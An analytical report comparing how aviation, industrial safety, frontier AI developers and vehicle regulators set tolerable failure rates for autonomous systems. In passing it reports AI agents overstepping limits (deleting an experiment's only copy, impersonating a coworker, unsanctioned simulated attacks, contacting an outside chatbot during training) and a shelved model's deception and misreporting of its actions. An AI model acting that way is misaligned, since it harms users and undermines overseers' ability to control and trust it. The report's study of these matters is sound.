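# How organizations disagree about acceptable error rates for autonomous agents

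## What counts as an error, a rate and a tolerance

An autonomous agent is a system that acts or decides without a person approving each step. Examples include a driverless taxi, a device that makes a diagnosis from a photograph of the retina, and a software agent that processes insurance claims. These systems sometimes fail, so the organizations that build, approve or use them must decide how much failure to accept. Some organizations write down their limit, while others show it only by how they behave. These limits differ by many orders of magnitude.

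The US Federal Aviation Administration works to a target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, as Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues report in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026). Office work can have much looser targets. In *READY or Not* (2026), Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues tested AI agents on auditing patient records. Two agents were each right about 73% of the time on their own, but qualified for a 76% reliability target on the assumption that people would review roughly 30% of one agent's cases and 39% of the other's.

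The aviation figure is a rate of catastrophes per hour of flight and the other is a rate of wrong verdicts per patient record, so comparing them doesn't show how much more careful aviation is. Judging whether two organizations disagree requires knowing what each counts as a failure, how many chances to fail it counts, and how much harm a failure does.

### Errors, exposure and severity

An error rate is the number of errors, under a stated definition of "error", divided by the amount of exposure. Exposure is whatever the organization counts as an opportunity to fail, such as miles, patients, tasks or hours. Severity is how much harm an error does.

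A hypothetical delivery robot makes 10,000 trips in a year and spends 5,000 hours on the pavement. Each trip takes about 200 actions, such as crossing a kerb, giving way to a pram or unlocking the lid. The robot's log records 4,000 wrong actions, 300 parcels that never arrived and injuries to two people.

| Errors counted | Exposure | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 wrong actions | 2,000,000 actions | 0.2% |
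| 300 failed deliveries | 10,000 trips | 3% |
| 2 injuries | 10,000 trips | 0.02%, or 1 in 5,000 |
| 2 injuries | 5,000 hours | 1 per 2,500 hours |

The robot's manufacturer can truthfully advertise 99.8% accuracy while customers complain that three parcels in a hundred go missing. Whether one injury in 5,000 trips is acceptable depends partly on the comparator, the person or system whose rate the robot is judged against. The robot is safer than bicycle couriers if they injure someone once in 3,000 trips, but ten times worse than couriers on foot if they do so once in 50,000.

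The numerator of an error rate is as much a choice as the denominator. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied 2,518 runs of AI agents and found some that passed their final check after doing irreversible damage. One agent ran out of disk space while building a software project and cleared the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. A count of finished tasks would record no error for that run. Strict marking can instead raise the error rate. Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026), in *APIFlow-Bench*, gave agents chains of up to 20 linked software tasks. On the longest chains, excluding groups of tasks that no model could pass at that length, 77% of the failed runs had done the underlying work correctly and gone wrong only in the final answer. A manager who reads every answer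 might forgive many of those errors, but they could cause wrong payments in a system that acts on the answer automatically.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) follows established engineering practice in separating a fault (a candidate cause), an error (a deviation in the system's state) and a failure (a breach of what the service is supposed to deliver). A malformed command that the agent notices and corrects is an error without a failure. An unauthorized disclosure of data is a failure even if the final answer is right. Organizations that publish an "error rate" often mean failures of a particular kind, so the number is of little use without the definition.

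Exposure is especially hard to define for software agents. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that had to ask a coworker called Alex Turner, over the company chat, where some code was stored, then copy the code and start a server. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent 81 turns waiting for a reply. The run lasted 22 minutes and contained 98 actions, but the agent made only two changes to anything outside itself, and both were wrong. This can be counted as one failure in one task, two bad changes out of two, or two mistakes in 98 actions. To choose between these counts, Chatrath and colleagues sensibly say that the unit testers sample must match the unit the claim is about. Ten runs on the same patient record are evidence about one record, and a hundred records from one hospital are weaker evidence about hospitals in general than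 a hundred records from many hospitals would be.

Severity is harder to include in a rate. Rabanser and colleagues compute an agent's risk as the probability that it breaks a constraint, multiplied by the expected severity when it does, with weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0 for low, medium and high severity. An agent that commits a low-severity violation in 4% of tasks and one that commits a high-severity violation in 1% of tasks therefore both score 0.01, though few organizations would consider them equally acceptable. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability average because an average can hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1%. The aviation target avoids the problem because it covers only the worst class of outcome.

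### Appetite and tolerance

Risk appetite is the kind and amount of risk an organization is willing to take to pursue its aims. Risk tolerance is the measurable limit beyond which it will stop, restrict or change a system. ISACA, a professional association for people who audit and govern information technology, illustrates the difference with a travel company that runs a customer-service chatbot. The company's risk appetite allows a "moderate level of risk" from new technology if the technology significantly improves customer engagement and efficiency. Its risk tolerance is an error rate below 1% on bookings and inquiries and downtime of at most 0.5% of operating hours, and it takes corrective action if the chatbot exceeds either limit.

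A log could prove, or nearly prove, that the company had breached its tolerance, but not that it had exceeded its appetite. The proof might be incomplete because ISACA's model answer, though written to teach the concept, doesn't specify whether a ten-message conversation with one wrong reply counts as one error in ten or one in one. Elsewhere in the same guidance, the chatbot's ceiling on incorrect responses is 0.5% of interactions.

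The chatbot's 1% is an explicit tolerance, because somebody wrote it down. Laws, standards, trial protocols and contracts can also contain explicit tolerances. An implicit tolerance is one that an observer infers from what an organization allows, reviews, insures or stops. Wang and colleagues cite a study of 86 deployed agent systems in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. Probably few of those companies have a written rule against longer runs, but their practice limits how far an unnoticed error can spread. Inferring a tolerance from this practice is unreliable, since the companies may have kept runs short mainly because long ones cost too much or the agents couldn't handle them.

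### Who can enforce a limit

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) divides the work of managing AI risk among developers, deployers, regulators, standards bodies, researchers and outside evaluators. Legislators and insurers can also enforce a limit, but researchers mostly can't.

Suppose a company wants to run delivery robots in a city. The legislature can ban them from the pavement, or require a permit and set penalties, and it can leave the acceptable error rate to a regulator. The regulator acts mainly through the permit. Within its statutory powers, it can refuse the permit, add conditions, demand incident reports or suspend the fleet.

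A standards body has no such powers. It publishes definitions and tests, which bind only those who adopt them or who must meet them because a law, a regulator or a contract refers to them. (Standards do not even agree on what risk is: as Ziosi and colleagues point out, one widely used guide defines it by the probability and severity of harm to people, and another as the effect of uncertainty on an organization's objectives.)

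The developer that makes the robot decides when to release it, can cap its speed in software, and can forbid certain uses in its contracts. The deployer, which runs the robots day to day, chooses the streets and the parcels, decides how many people watch the fleet, and can take a robot out of service immediately without asking anybody. An insurer can raise the premium, exclude injuries to pedestrians or refuse to cover the fleet. It cannot forbid anything directly, but a refusal has much the same effect as a ban where the law requires insurance.

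### How errors compound over steps

Tests often measure single steps, while the people who set limits care about whole tasks. If every step succeeds with probability *p*, and the steps fail independently of one another, then the probability that all *n* steps succeed is *p* multiplied by itself *n* times:

P(all *n* steps succeed) = *p*ⁿ

If an agent gets each step right 98% of the time, its chance of completing ten steps without an error is 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82, so nearly one ten-step task in five contains an error. Wang and colleagues calculate that at 99% per step, the chance of a flawless run drops below one half at 69 steps. An organization that wants 98% of ten-step tasks to be free of errors needs each step to succeed about 99.8% of the time.

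The delivery robot shows how badly the formula *p*ⁿ can overestimate failures. With 0.2% of actions wrong and 200 actions per trip, it gives 0.998²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.67, which would mean about a third of trips going wrong. In the log, 3% of trips went wrong. The formula gives the chance of making no errors at all, but a system that can recover from errors can succeed despite making some. When the robot clips a kerb, it backs up and tries again, and most of its errors never affect the customer.

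Wang and colleagues use a small model with illustrative values to estimate how much recovery matters. At each step, an agent that is on track has a 3% chance of picking up an error, and an agent carrying an error has a 5% chance of failing permanently. If agents can't recover from errors, about 10% of runs get through 100 steps without permanent failure. That rises to about 60% if an agent carrying an error has a 25% chance of recovering at each step.

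Independence can also fail because the steps in a job tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose an agent handles nine kinds of job perfectly and always fails at a tenth. Its average is 90% per step, so the formula predicts that it will finish 12% of 20-step jobs, but if each job is of a single kind, it finishes 90% of them. A similar effect may explain a result from Wan and colleagues. GPT-5.5 averaged 94.9% on individual tasks, which predicts about 35% on chains of 20, but it scored 72.7%. They suggest that a model that handles the early parts of a simulated system tends to handle the later parts as well. They also acknowledge that part of the gap is an artefact, because their marking of a chain skips some of the intermediate checks.

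Dependence between steps can also make results worse. Rahman and colleagues found that one wrong step made the next roughly 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong, and that agents solved the task in only 30.5% of runs after a first mistake. A per-step error rate measured in short, fresh tests will therefore tend to understate how many errors accumulate in a long run after the first.

Some researchers have made the same assumption about time instead of steps. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that an agent runs a constant risk of failure for each minute a human would need for the task. Its success rate would then fall exponentially as tasks get longer, and the tasks it could finish 80% of the time would be about a third as long as those it could finish half the time. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes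 On*, Ord later withdrew the idea and concluded that the risk falls as a task proceeds.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that success curves alone cannot settle this debate. If some tasks are hard and others easy, each with its own constant risk, the agent fails most of the hard ones early, and the tasks that remain are mostly easy. The pooled risk then falls even though the risk within each task stays the same. Repeated runs of the same task can help distinguish this effect from a real fall in risk within tasks. Zhao's reanalysis of such runs counts against a constant or falling risk for five leading models, but it rests on assumptions that the data cannot test. In a newer dataset, the result depends on how the testers obtained the human times.

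*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, treats the idea that independent errors compound over a run as "a useful null model" rather than a confirmed law, which seems right. The survey's alternative is no more reassuring, since it holds that runs either go fine or derail completely, with no reliable way yet to predict which.

### What a clean record proves

Very safe systems raise a different problem. Nothing has gone wrong so far, and somebody wants to know how much that is worth.

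Suppose a system passes *n* independent trials without a failure, and call its unknown failure rate *q*. The probability of such a clean record is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *q* is the rate at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance of happening; at any higher rate, the record would have been luckier still. So:

(1 − *q*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *q*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *q* is small, ln(1 − *q*) is close to −*q*, which leaves

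*q* ≈ 3/*n*

By the rule of three, the failure rate after *n* trials without a failure could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. After 300 clean trials, that is 1%. The approximation is slightly too high in short tests. The exact bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics research, calculates as 13.9% after 20 clean trials and 5.8% after 50, where the approximation gives 15% and 6%. A single failure in the *n* trials raises the 3 to about 4.7.

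The rule has a long history in medicine. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) presented it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to fellow surgeons who were claiming no deaths, or even no complications, from keyhole operations. Drug regulators require it for side effects that never appeared in a trial, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, although it can make a rare side effect look more common than it is, since 3/*n* is an upper limit rather than an estimate. Researchers now also apply the rule to AI agents. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark for agents that manage computer networks, calls for a few hundred runs in each test condition before anyone claims that an agent does damage less than 1% of the time.

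All of this assumes that *n* reflects how much evidence there is. *Physical AI* warns that robot trials may share a setup or an operator, in which case 300 trials can carry much less information than 300 independent ones. The medical guide *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* raises the question of how carefully anyone looked for harm. A delivery robot's 3,000 trips without a recorded injury are weak evidence of safety if the robot cannot detect that it has run over someone's foot. After a software update, the earlier trips may not be a reliable guide to how the new version performs.

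The unit also matters here. Three hundred clean steps support a failure rate below 1% per step, but if failures are independent, a 1% rate would still put at least one error in about 18% of 20-step tasks. Stricter limits require much longer error-free records. To support a claim of fewer than one injury in 10,000 trips, the robot's operator needs 30,000 trips without an injury. An aircraft maker claiming fewer than one catastrophe in a billion flight hours would need three billion hours without one.

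## Limits on catastrophic harm in aviation, industry and frontier AI

Regulators hold every large aircraft they certify to the one-in-a-billion limit, even though no manufacturer flies a new airliner for three billion hours before selling it. That limit is an absolute ceiling, a maximum probability of severe harm that stays the same however well human pilots and rival aircraft perform. Chemical plants and nuclear power stations have ceilings of this kind too. Companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, also promise to stay within limits set in advance, but those limits mostly concern what a model can do and don't set a maximum probability of disaster.

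### One in a billion flight hours

Aviation regulators set limits for "failure conditions", which are states of the aircraft caused by one or more faults, such as the loss of all airspeed readings or a thrust reverser opening in flight. Engineers sort these conditions by severity, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's guidance for large aeroplanes, AMC 25.1309, sets a maximum probability for each class. American practice is very similar.

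| Severity | Typical effect | Maximum average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort for passengers | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people aboard | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

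The one-in-a-billion limit applies to each failure condition separately, so an aircraft with a hundred possible catastrophic failure conditions could meet the limit on each and still suffer a catastrophe every ten million hours. Although the limit is now absolute, regulators derived it from the accident record of older aircraft. According to the European guidance, past experience suggested about one serious accident per million flight hours, of which aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they set an overall limit of one accident per ten million hours for all systems together. Nobody could check a design against that overall limit until every system had been analysed, so regulators assumed that an aircraft has about 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions and divided the limit equally among them. The guidance itself calls this assumption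 arbitrary.

A separate rule forbids any single failure from causing a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is. This protects against mistakes in the arithmetic.

Aviation regulators do not assign software a failure probability. Hardware wears out and breaks at rates that engineers can measure, but a programming error produces the same wrong result every time the triggering inputs occur. Its failure rate depends on how often those inputs occur, which nobody knows for an undiscovered error. Regulators therefore accept a standard called DO-178C, which prescribes how carefully a company must develop and check its software. If a failure could be catastrophic, the software is "level A", and its developers must meet 71 objectives, 30 of them with an independent check. This work includes showing that the tests exercise every condition that can change a decision in the code. Software whose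 failure would have only minor effects is "level D" and has 26 objectives.

Meeting the 71 objectives makes software errors less likely, but no one has shown that it reduces the software's failure rate to one per billion hours. The aviation limit therefore combines a calculated failure probability for hardware with a judgment that software is acceptable if it is developed carefully enough.

### Safety integrity levels

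Industrial plants rely on equipment designed to prevent accidents, such as a sensor and valve that shut down an overheating reactor. IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for electronic safety systems, grades such equipment by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4. The 2010 edition has two tables of limits, one for "low demand" systems, which have to act no more than once a year, and one for systems that act more often or work continuously.

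| Level | Low demand: probability of dangerous failure per demand | High demand or continuous: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |

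Reading a number from the wrong column produces an error of a factor of ten thousand. But the two columns are closer than they look, because a year has 8,760 hours. A system that faces one demand a year and fails on one in 10,000 fails about once in 88 million hours.

The company, not the standard, sets the acceptable accident rate, often under pressure from a regulator, and then works out how reliable its safety system must be. Suppose a reactor overheats once every ten years, and would explode each time if nothing stopped it. If the company will accept one explosion in 50,000 years, its shutdown system may fail at most once in every 5,000 times it is needed, which calls for SIL 3.

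As in aviation, these rates apply to random hardware failures, while software has to meet requirements on how it is developed. For each level, IEC 61508 lists techniques that it recommends or discourages. At SIL 4, it highly recommends formal methods, which prove mathematically that a design has certain properties. At SIL 2 and above, it recommends against using artificial intelligence to correct faults.

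The most demanding SIL 4 figure, one dangerous failure in a billion hours, is numerically the same as the aviation limit, but the two measure different things. A dangerous failure of a guard on a factory press might cause one worker to lose a hand, or hurt nobody if the press is idle, whereas a catastrophic failure condition in an airliner will probably kill everyone aboard.

### As low as reasonably practicable

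Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), sets out its limits on risk in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). It treats a person's annual risk of death as intolerable above 1 in 1,000 for workers and above 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have the risk imposed on them. It regards an annual risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable for both groups. It also treats the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people at a single industrial site as intolerable if the estimated frequency exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. These figures are guidelines rather than law.

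Between the upper and lower limits, an employer must reduce the risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The duty comes from the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974. Its meaning comes from a 1949 case, *Edwards v National Coal Board*, under which an employer may decline a safety measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove.

Consider a machine that gives each of ten workers a 1 in 20,000 chance of dying every year. Over 20 years, the expected number of deaths is 0.01. If preventing a death is worth £2 million, removing the risk entirely is worth £20,000, and an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject a guard that costs £50,000. An employer who has to spend up to three times the benefit must buy it. (The HSE has no fixed multiple, and expects a larger one where the risk is higher.)

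Under ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), a factory whose risk is a tenth of the ceiling still breaks the law if it refuses a cheap safety improvement. The ceiling therefore affects safety less than its prominence suggests, and an error in setting it matters less than it would if companies could stop once they met it.

### How to verify a rate nobody can test

The main objection to very low ceilings is that nobody can verify them by testing. Under the rule of three, verifying a ceiling of one failure in a billion hours takes three billion hours without a failure, which a thousand aircraft flying ten hours a day would need about 820 years to accumulate. Even the upper limit of SIL 4 for continuous systems, one failure in 100 million hours, would take 300 million failure-free hours to verify. Butler and Finelli made this argument about software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the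 Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). In the same year, Littlewood and Strigini showed that if a system has run for a certain time without failing, and there is no other evidence about it, the chance that it will run for the same time again without failing is only about even.

Engineers reply that they don't need to test the whole system, because they can calculate its failure rate from those of its parts. Suppose a flight computer fails once in 100,000 hours. Under the rule of three, supporting that claim takes 300,000 hours without a failure, which a hundred computers on test benches can accumulate in about four months. If an aircraft carries two such computers, either of which can fly it, and they fail independently, the probability that both fail in the same hour is 1 in 10 billion, a tenth of the limit.

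The calculation holds only if the computers fail independently. If just 1% of failures affect both computers at once, perhaps because they share a power supply, both will fail about once in 10 million hours, a hundred times as often as the limit allows. A third identical computer on the same supply would hardly help. Independence is especially hard to achieve in software, because two copies of a program contain the same errors. Having separate teams write separate programs helps less than one might hope. Knight and Leveson (1986) ran a million tests on 27 independently written versions of a program and found that different versions failed on the same inputs much more often than chance would predict.

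The other reply is to rely on service history, since airlines collect far more flight hours than any test programme and regulators can order changes after a near miss. But experience accumulates slowly for rare aircraft. Concorde made about 80,000 flights over 24 years before its first fatal accident in 2000. Even the day before the crash, that record couldn't have supported a claim that the fatal accident rate was below about one in 27,000 flights.

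Design analysis also depends on judging the severity of a failure correctly. Boeing classed an unintended activation of MCAS, the 737 MAX software that pushed the aircraft's nose down, as "major" in normal flight because it assumed pilots would quickly correct it. That classification made the failure subject to the 1 in 100,000 limit and allowed the software to rely on a single sensor. In 2018 and 2019, two aircraft crashed after the sensor gave false readings, killing 346 people.

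In practice, one in a billion is more a design requirement than a measured rate. To meet it, engineers have to look for shared causes of failure and add backups. The requirement has worked well in an industry that investigates its accidents and changes its designs slowly. Frontier AI developers investigate accidents less and change their designs faster.

### Capability thresholds

Most frontier developers use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they promise extra safeguards. They reason that a model can't help a novice make a biological weapon without the relevant capability, and that they can test for that capability before releasing the model. They don't have to estimate how many people want such a weapon or how often they would succeed.

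OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two capability thresholds, "High" and "Critical". OpenAI doesn't release a model with a "High" capability until the associated risks have been "sufficiently minimized". A "Critical" capability also requires safeguards during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends the safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

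In cybersecurity, a Critical model can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* in September 2026 that Astra was its first model to reach that level. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had begun rewriting the framework in August, when Astra was approaching the threshold. The company still released GPT-6 Astra. Crossing even the highest threshold triggers safeguards rather than a ban, so the public's risk depends on how well those safeguards are required to work.

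*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 companies and found that none had specified a measurable limit, such as a success rate below 1% for jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safety training. Even a 1% success rate would allow about 100 successful jailbreaks if a thousand malicious users each made ten attempts.

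Some thresholds do contain numbers. Stelling and colleagues cite OpenAI's threshold for AI that improves itself. A model reaches this threshold if it lets the company make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustain that pace for several months. The threshold measures speed and does not include a probability that such progress would end badly.

Regulation has so far followed the same approach. Developers can use the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under its safety chapter, they must estimate the probability and severity of each major risk, in numbers or in words. They must also define measurable risk tiers, mainly by capability, add a safety margin, and justify their view that the remaining risk is acceptable. They may not go ahead if it isn't, but the Code lets each developer decide what "acceptable"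 means.

OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May in response to the Code and a similar Californian law. The framework covers the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. It sorts models into three tiers for cyberattacks, for weapons and for loss of control, and treats a model as having reached a tier if tests can't rule it out. OpenAI won't deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable levels". The passages on accepting risk contain no maximum probability, although OpenAI says it estimates the probability of harm for all three kinds of risk.

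### Marginal risk

Several developers also judge a model by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to what other available models and tools already create. This makes sense because if anyone can download a model that explains how to attack a power grid, a company that withholds an equally capable model loses customers without making the grid much safer.

Stelling and colleagues found clauses of this kind in the frameworks of OpenAI and Anthropic. Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, which they assessed, the company might lower its required safeguards if a competitor had reached the same dangerous capability without equivalent protection, because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". Meta's commitment to stop development applies only to models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe.

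Risk can build up under this test because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose existing models create a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a disaster that kills 50 people, and a new model is allowed to raise the total risk by up to a tenth. If every release adds the full tenth, they all pass the test, but by the eighth the annual risk has passed 1 in 5,000, the frequency at which the HSE would call such a disaster at a factory intolerable. By the twentieth, it is about 1 in 1,500. Aviation regulators avoided this problem by setting a total risk for the whole aircraft and dividing it among the failure conditions.

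Developers can compare a model's risk with a fixed baseline instead of one that moves as new models are released. In the *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI measures how much a model helps a novice create a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. A model that adds little to its immediate predecessor can still cross the framework's threshold. Applying the same idea to safeguards would require a limit on total risk that all developers had to share, which no single company can set.

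### How developers score on risk tolerance

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a group that evaluates AI companies' risk management, assessed the safety frameworks that 12 companies had published after a summit in Seoul in 2024. They scored each company from 0% to 100% on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One researcher first scored each criterion, and two others then reviewed all 780 scores for consistency.

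Anthropic scored highest overall with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practices found among the 12 would have scored 54%. Much of the shortfall therefore comes from companies not doing what a competitor already does.

The scores for stating a risk tolerance were lower still. Meta received 22%, OpenAI 16% and xAI 13%, and almost all the rest were below 10%. Most companies described in words what they wanted to prevent, and Meta did so for every kind of risk it covered. None combined a severity with a probability or documented a process for choosing its tolerance. Google DeepMind declined to set acceptance criteria for the risk of a model pursuing its own goals, saying its thresholds for that risk were exploratory.

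The gap is easiest to see beside the limits from other industries.

| Source of the limit | Harm | Maximum probability |
|---|---|---|
| European aviation guidance | A catastrophic failure condition | 1 in 1 billion per flight hour |
| HSE | 50 or more deaths from one accident at an industrial site | 1 in 5,000 per year |
| OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage | None stated |
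| xAI's framework | More than 100 deaths or over $1 billion of damage | None stated |
| OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* | Death or grave injury of thousands, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage | None stated |

OpenAI appears twice because it has one severity threshold for its legal obligations and another for its own policy. The monetary amounts differ by a factor of at least 100.

Stelling and colleagues read only the frameworks, so a low score doesn't prove dangerous conduct. A company with strict unpublished rules would score badly, and one that broke its published promises could score well. They also scored companies against an ideal that SaferAI's researchers had helped devise, and SaferAI had contributed to the framework of one of the companies, G42. Some companies have since changed their frameworks, including Anthropic, which replaced its own in February 2026. Still, the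 absence of any stated probability doesn't depend on how anyone weights the criteria.

### The model OpenAI shelved

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorized behaviour. Jain also described high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond the original request without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

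So OpenAI has a limit, and gave something up to enforce it. Neither Beaumont nor Ray reports how often the model had deceived its users or exceeded its instructions, or how often OpenAI would have allowed it to. The best clue is Kanchwala's (2026) report, in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of staying within its authorized scope and the other of reporting its own actions. This suggests that OpenAI set the limit relative to the previous model's performance.

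If so, the standard can't simply be that a new model must never behave worse than an old one. The UK's AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI did release, carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models (Jackson, 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*). The institute's tests differed from OpenAI's, and OpenAI may have had good reasons for treating the two models differently. Without a published limit, outsiders can't tell whether it applied the same standard to both.

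The decision also had little to do with the capability thresholds. Astra had already crossed the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and GPT-6.1 failed because of how it tended to behave. In the established process that Ziosi and colleagues describe, an organization sets its criteria for acceptable risk during planning, before it analyses particular risks. OpenAI may have done so privately, but the public learned of this criterion only when a model failed to meet it.

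In November OpenAI set out its approach in *Managing frontier AI risk*. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a detailed account from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reports that OpenAI divides a model's life into research, internal use and external release. A model must pass a safety review to move from one stage to the next. If the evidence of safety is insufficient, the company may halt training or forgo a release. The account does not give an acceptable failure rate for any stage.

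Once someone orders a research job to stop, OpenAI's central control system cuts off the model's output within 35 seconds. The company can measure and test this limit as often as it likes, and the limit reduces the harm an escaped model could do. But the 35 seconds start only with the order. On September 20, an agent in training sent a question to an external chatbot through a misconfigured part of the network. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began to investigate three minutes later. The job still ran for about another two and a half hours before staff stopped it, so a faster shutdown system would have saved little time.

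### Whether AI developers should publish numbers

Stelling and colleagues argue that a company without an explicit tolerance still sets one through its choice of safeguards, but outsiders can't examine it. Writing the limit down also makes it obvious when somebody loosens it. They cite xAI, whose draft framework contained specific capability thresholds that the final version left out. xAI's model Grok 4 exceeds the draft's thresholds on cybersecurity tests. Nobody could have noticed this if the draft had promised only to keep risks acceptable.

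One argument against setting a numerical limit for frontier AI is that there is too little data to support it. Airlines have decades of accident records and can measure exposure in flight hours. No one has comparable records of AI-assisted pandemics, and the probability of one depends on people who will change their methods when a safeguard stops them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published the day the company shelved GPT-6.1, calls safety cases (structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough) an "aspirational north star". OpenAI doubts that it can yet make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unforeseen complexity. A precise figure could therefore give false comfort, much as Boeing's "major" classification did.

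The law also gives developers a reason to avoid numeric limits. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time the developer violates its own framework, and a violation is easier to prove if the framework sets the limit at 1% rather than at "acceptable levels".

These objections are strong, but they apply less to a rough probability of catastrophe than to a precise one. Regulators chose the aviation limit by assuming a round number of failure conditions, and the limit has still been useful. OpenAI already says it estimates the probability of severe harm, so it could state the order of magnitude at which it would stop, even if its estimates were uncertain by a factor of ten.

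The objections hardly apply to limits on behaviour that developers can count. To support a claim that a model exceeds its authority in fewer than one task in 10,000, a developer needs 30,000 test runs without a violation, which is feasible for software. The measured rate may be too low, because a model might behave better under test than at work. According to Jackson, the AI Security Institute noted that GPT-6 Astra often seemed aware that it was in a simulation. This weakness doesn't justify keeping the pass mark secret, particularly when OpenAI has evidently measured these behaviours well enough to cancel a product.

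People also disagree about who should choose the pass mark. Jackson thinks OpenAI probably made the right decision but that no private company should be making it, because customers were threatening to move to Anthropic and weaker competitors have a strong incentive to release their models anyway. OpenAI has itself proposed that developers adopt shared limits and show that their safeguards are adequate before exceeding each one. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the first check would concern how well people can monitor a model, and the proposal leaves the exact threshold open.

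## Self-driving cars and the comparison with a human driver

Regulators of self-driving cars have mostly used a relative standard rather than a maximum probability of harm. Under this standard, a machine may fail no more often than a chosen human driver. This lets regulators avoid arguing about how many road deaths are acceptable, since the public already tolerates the number that human drivers cause. But the limit changes whenever the human rate does. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in 2013 and 1.26 in 2023, so a self-driving car with a steady rate of 1.2 would have been worse than average in 2013 and better than average in 2023.

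The standard also depends on which human driver the regulator chooses for comparison. The average crash rate for human drivers includes drunk people, exhausted people and teenagers looking at their phones. A careful driver crashes less often, but nobody knows exactly how much less, because highway agencies don't record careful drivers' mileage separately.

### The UN rules of June 2026

On June 24, 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted two parallel sets of rules for automated driving. *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026) explains that there are two because countries belong to different treaties. Regulation No. 185 is for places where an authority must approve a vehicle before anyone can sell it, such as Japan and the European Union, and it binds the countries that apply it. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is a template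 for a group that includes the United States, Canada and China, and each country decides whether and how to turn it into law.

Both require a car to be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver" and to pose no unreasonable risk. The manufacturer supports its claim to meet this standard with a safety case, which draws on simulation, track tests and driving on real roads. Auditors check the manufacturer's safety management system, its procedures for finding and dealing with hazards. Once the cars are on sale, the manufacturer must monitor them, report critical events promptly and submit safety data every year. The rules also assume that a car's software won't change how it drives by learning on the road, so the tested version stays in use until the next update.

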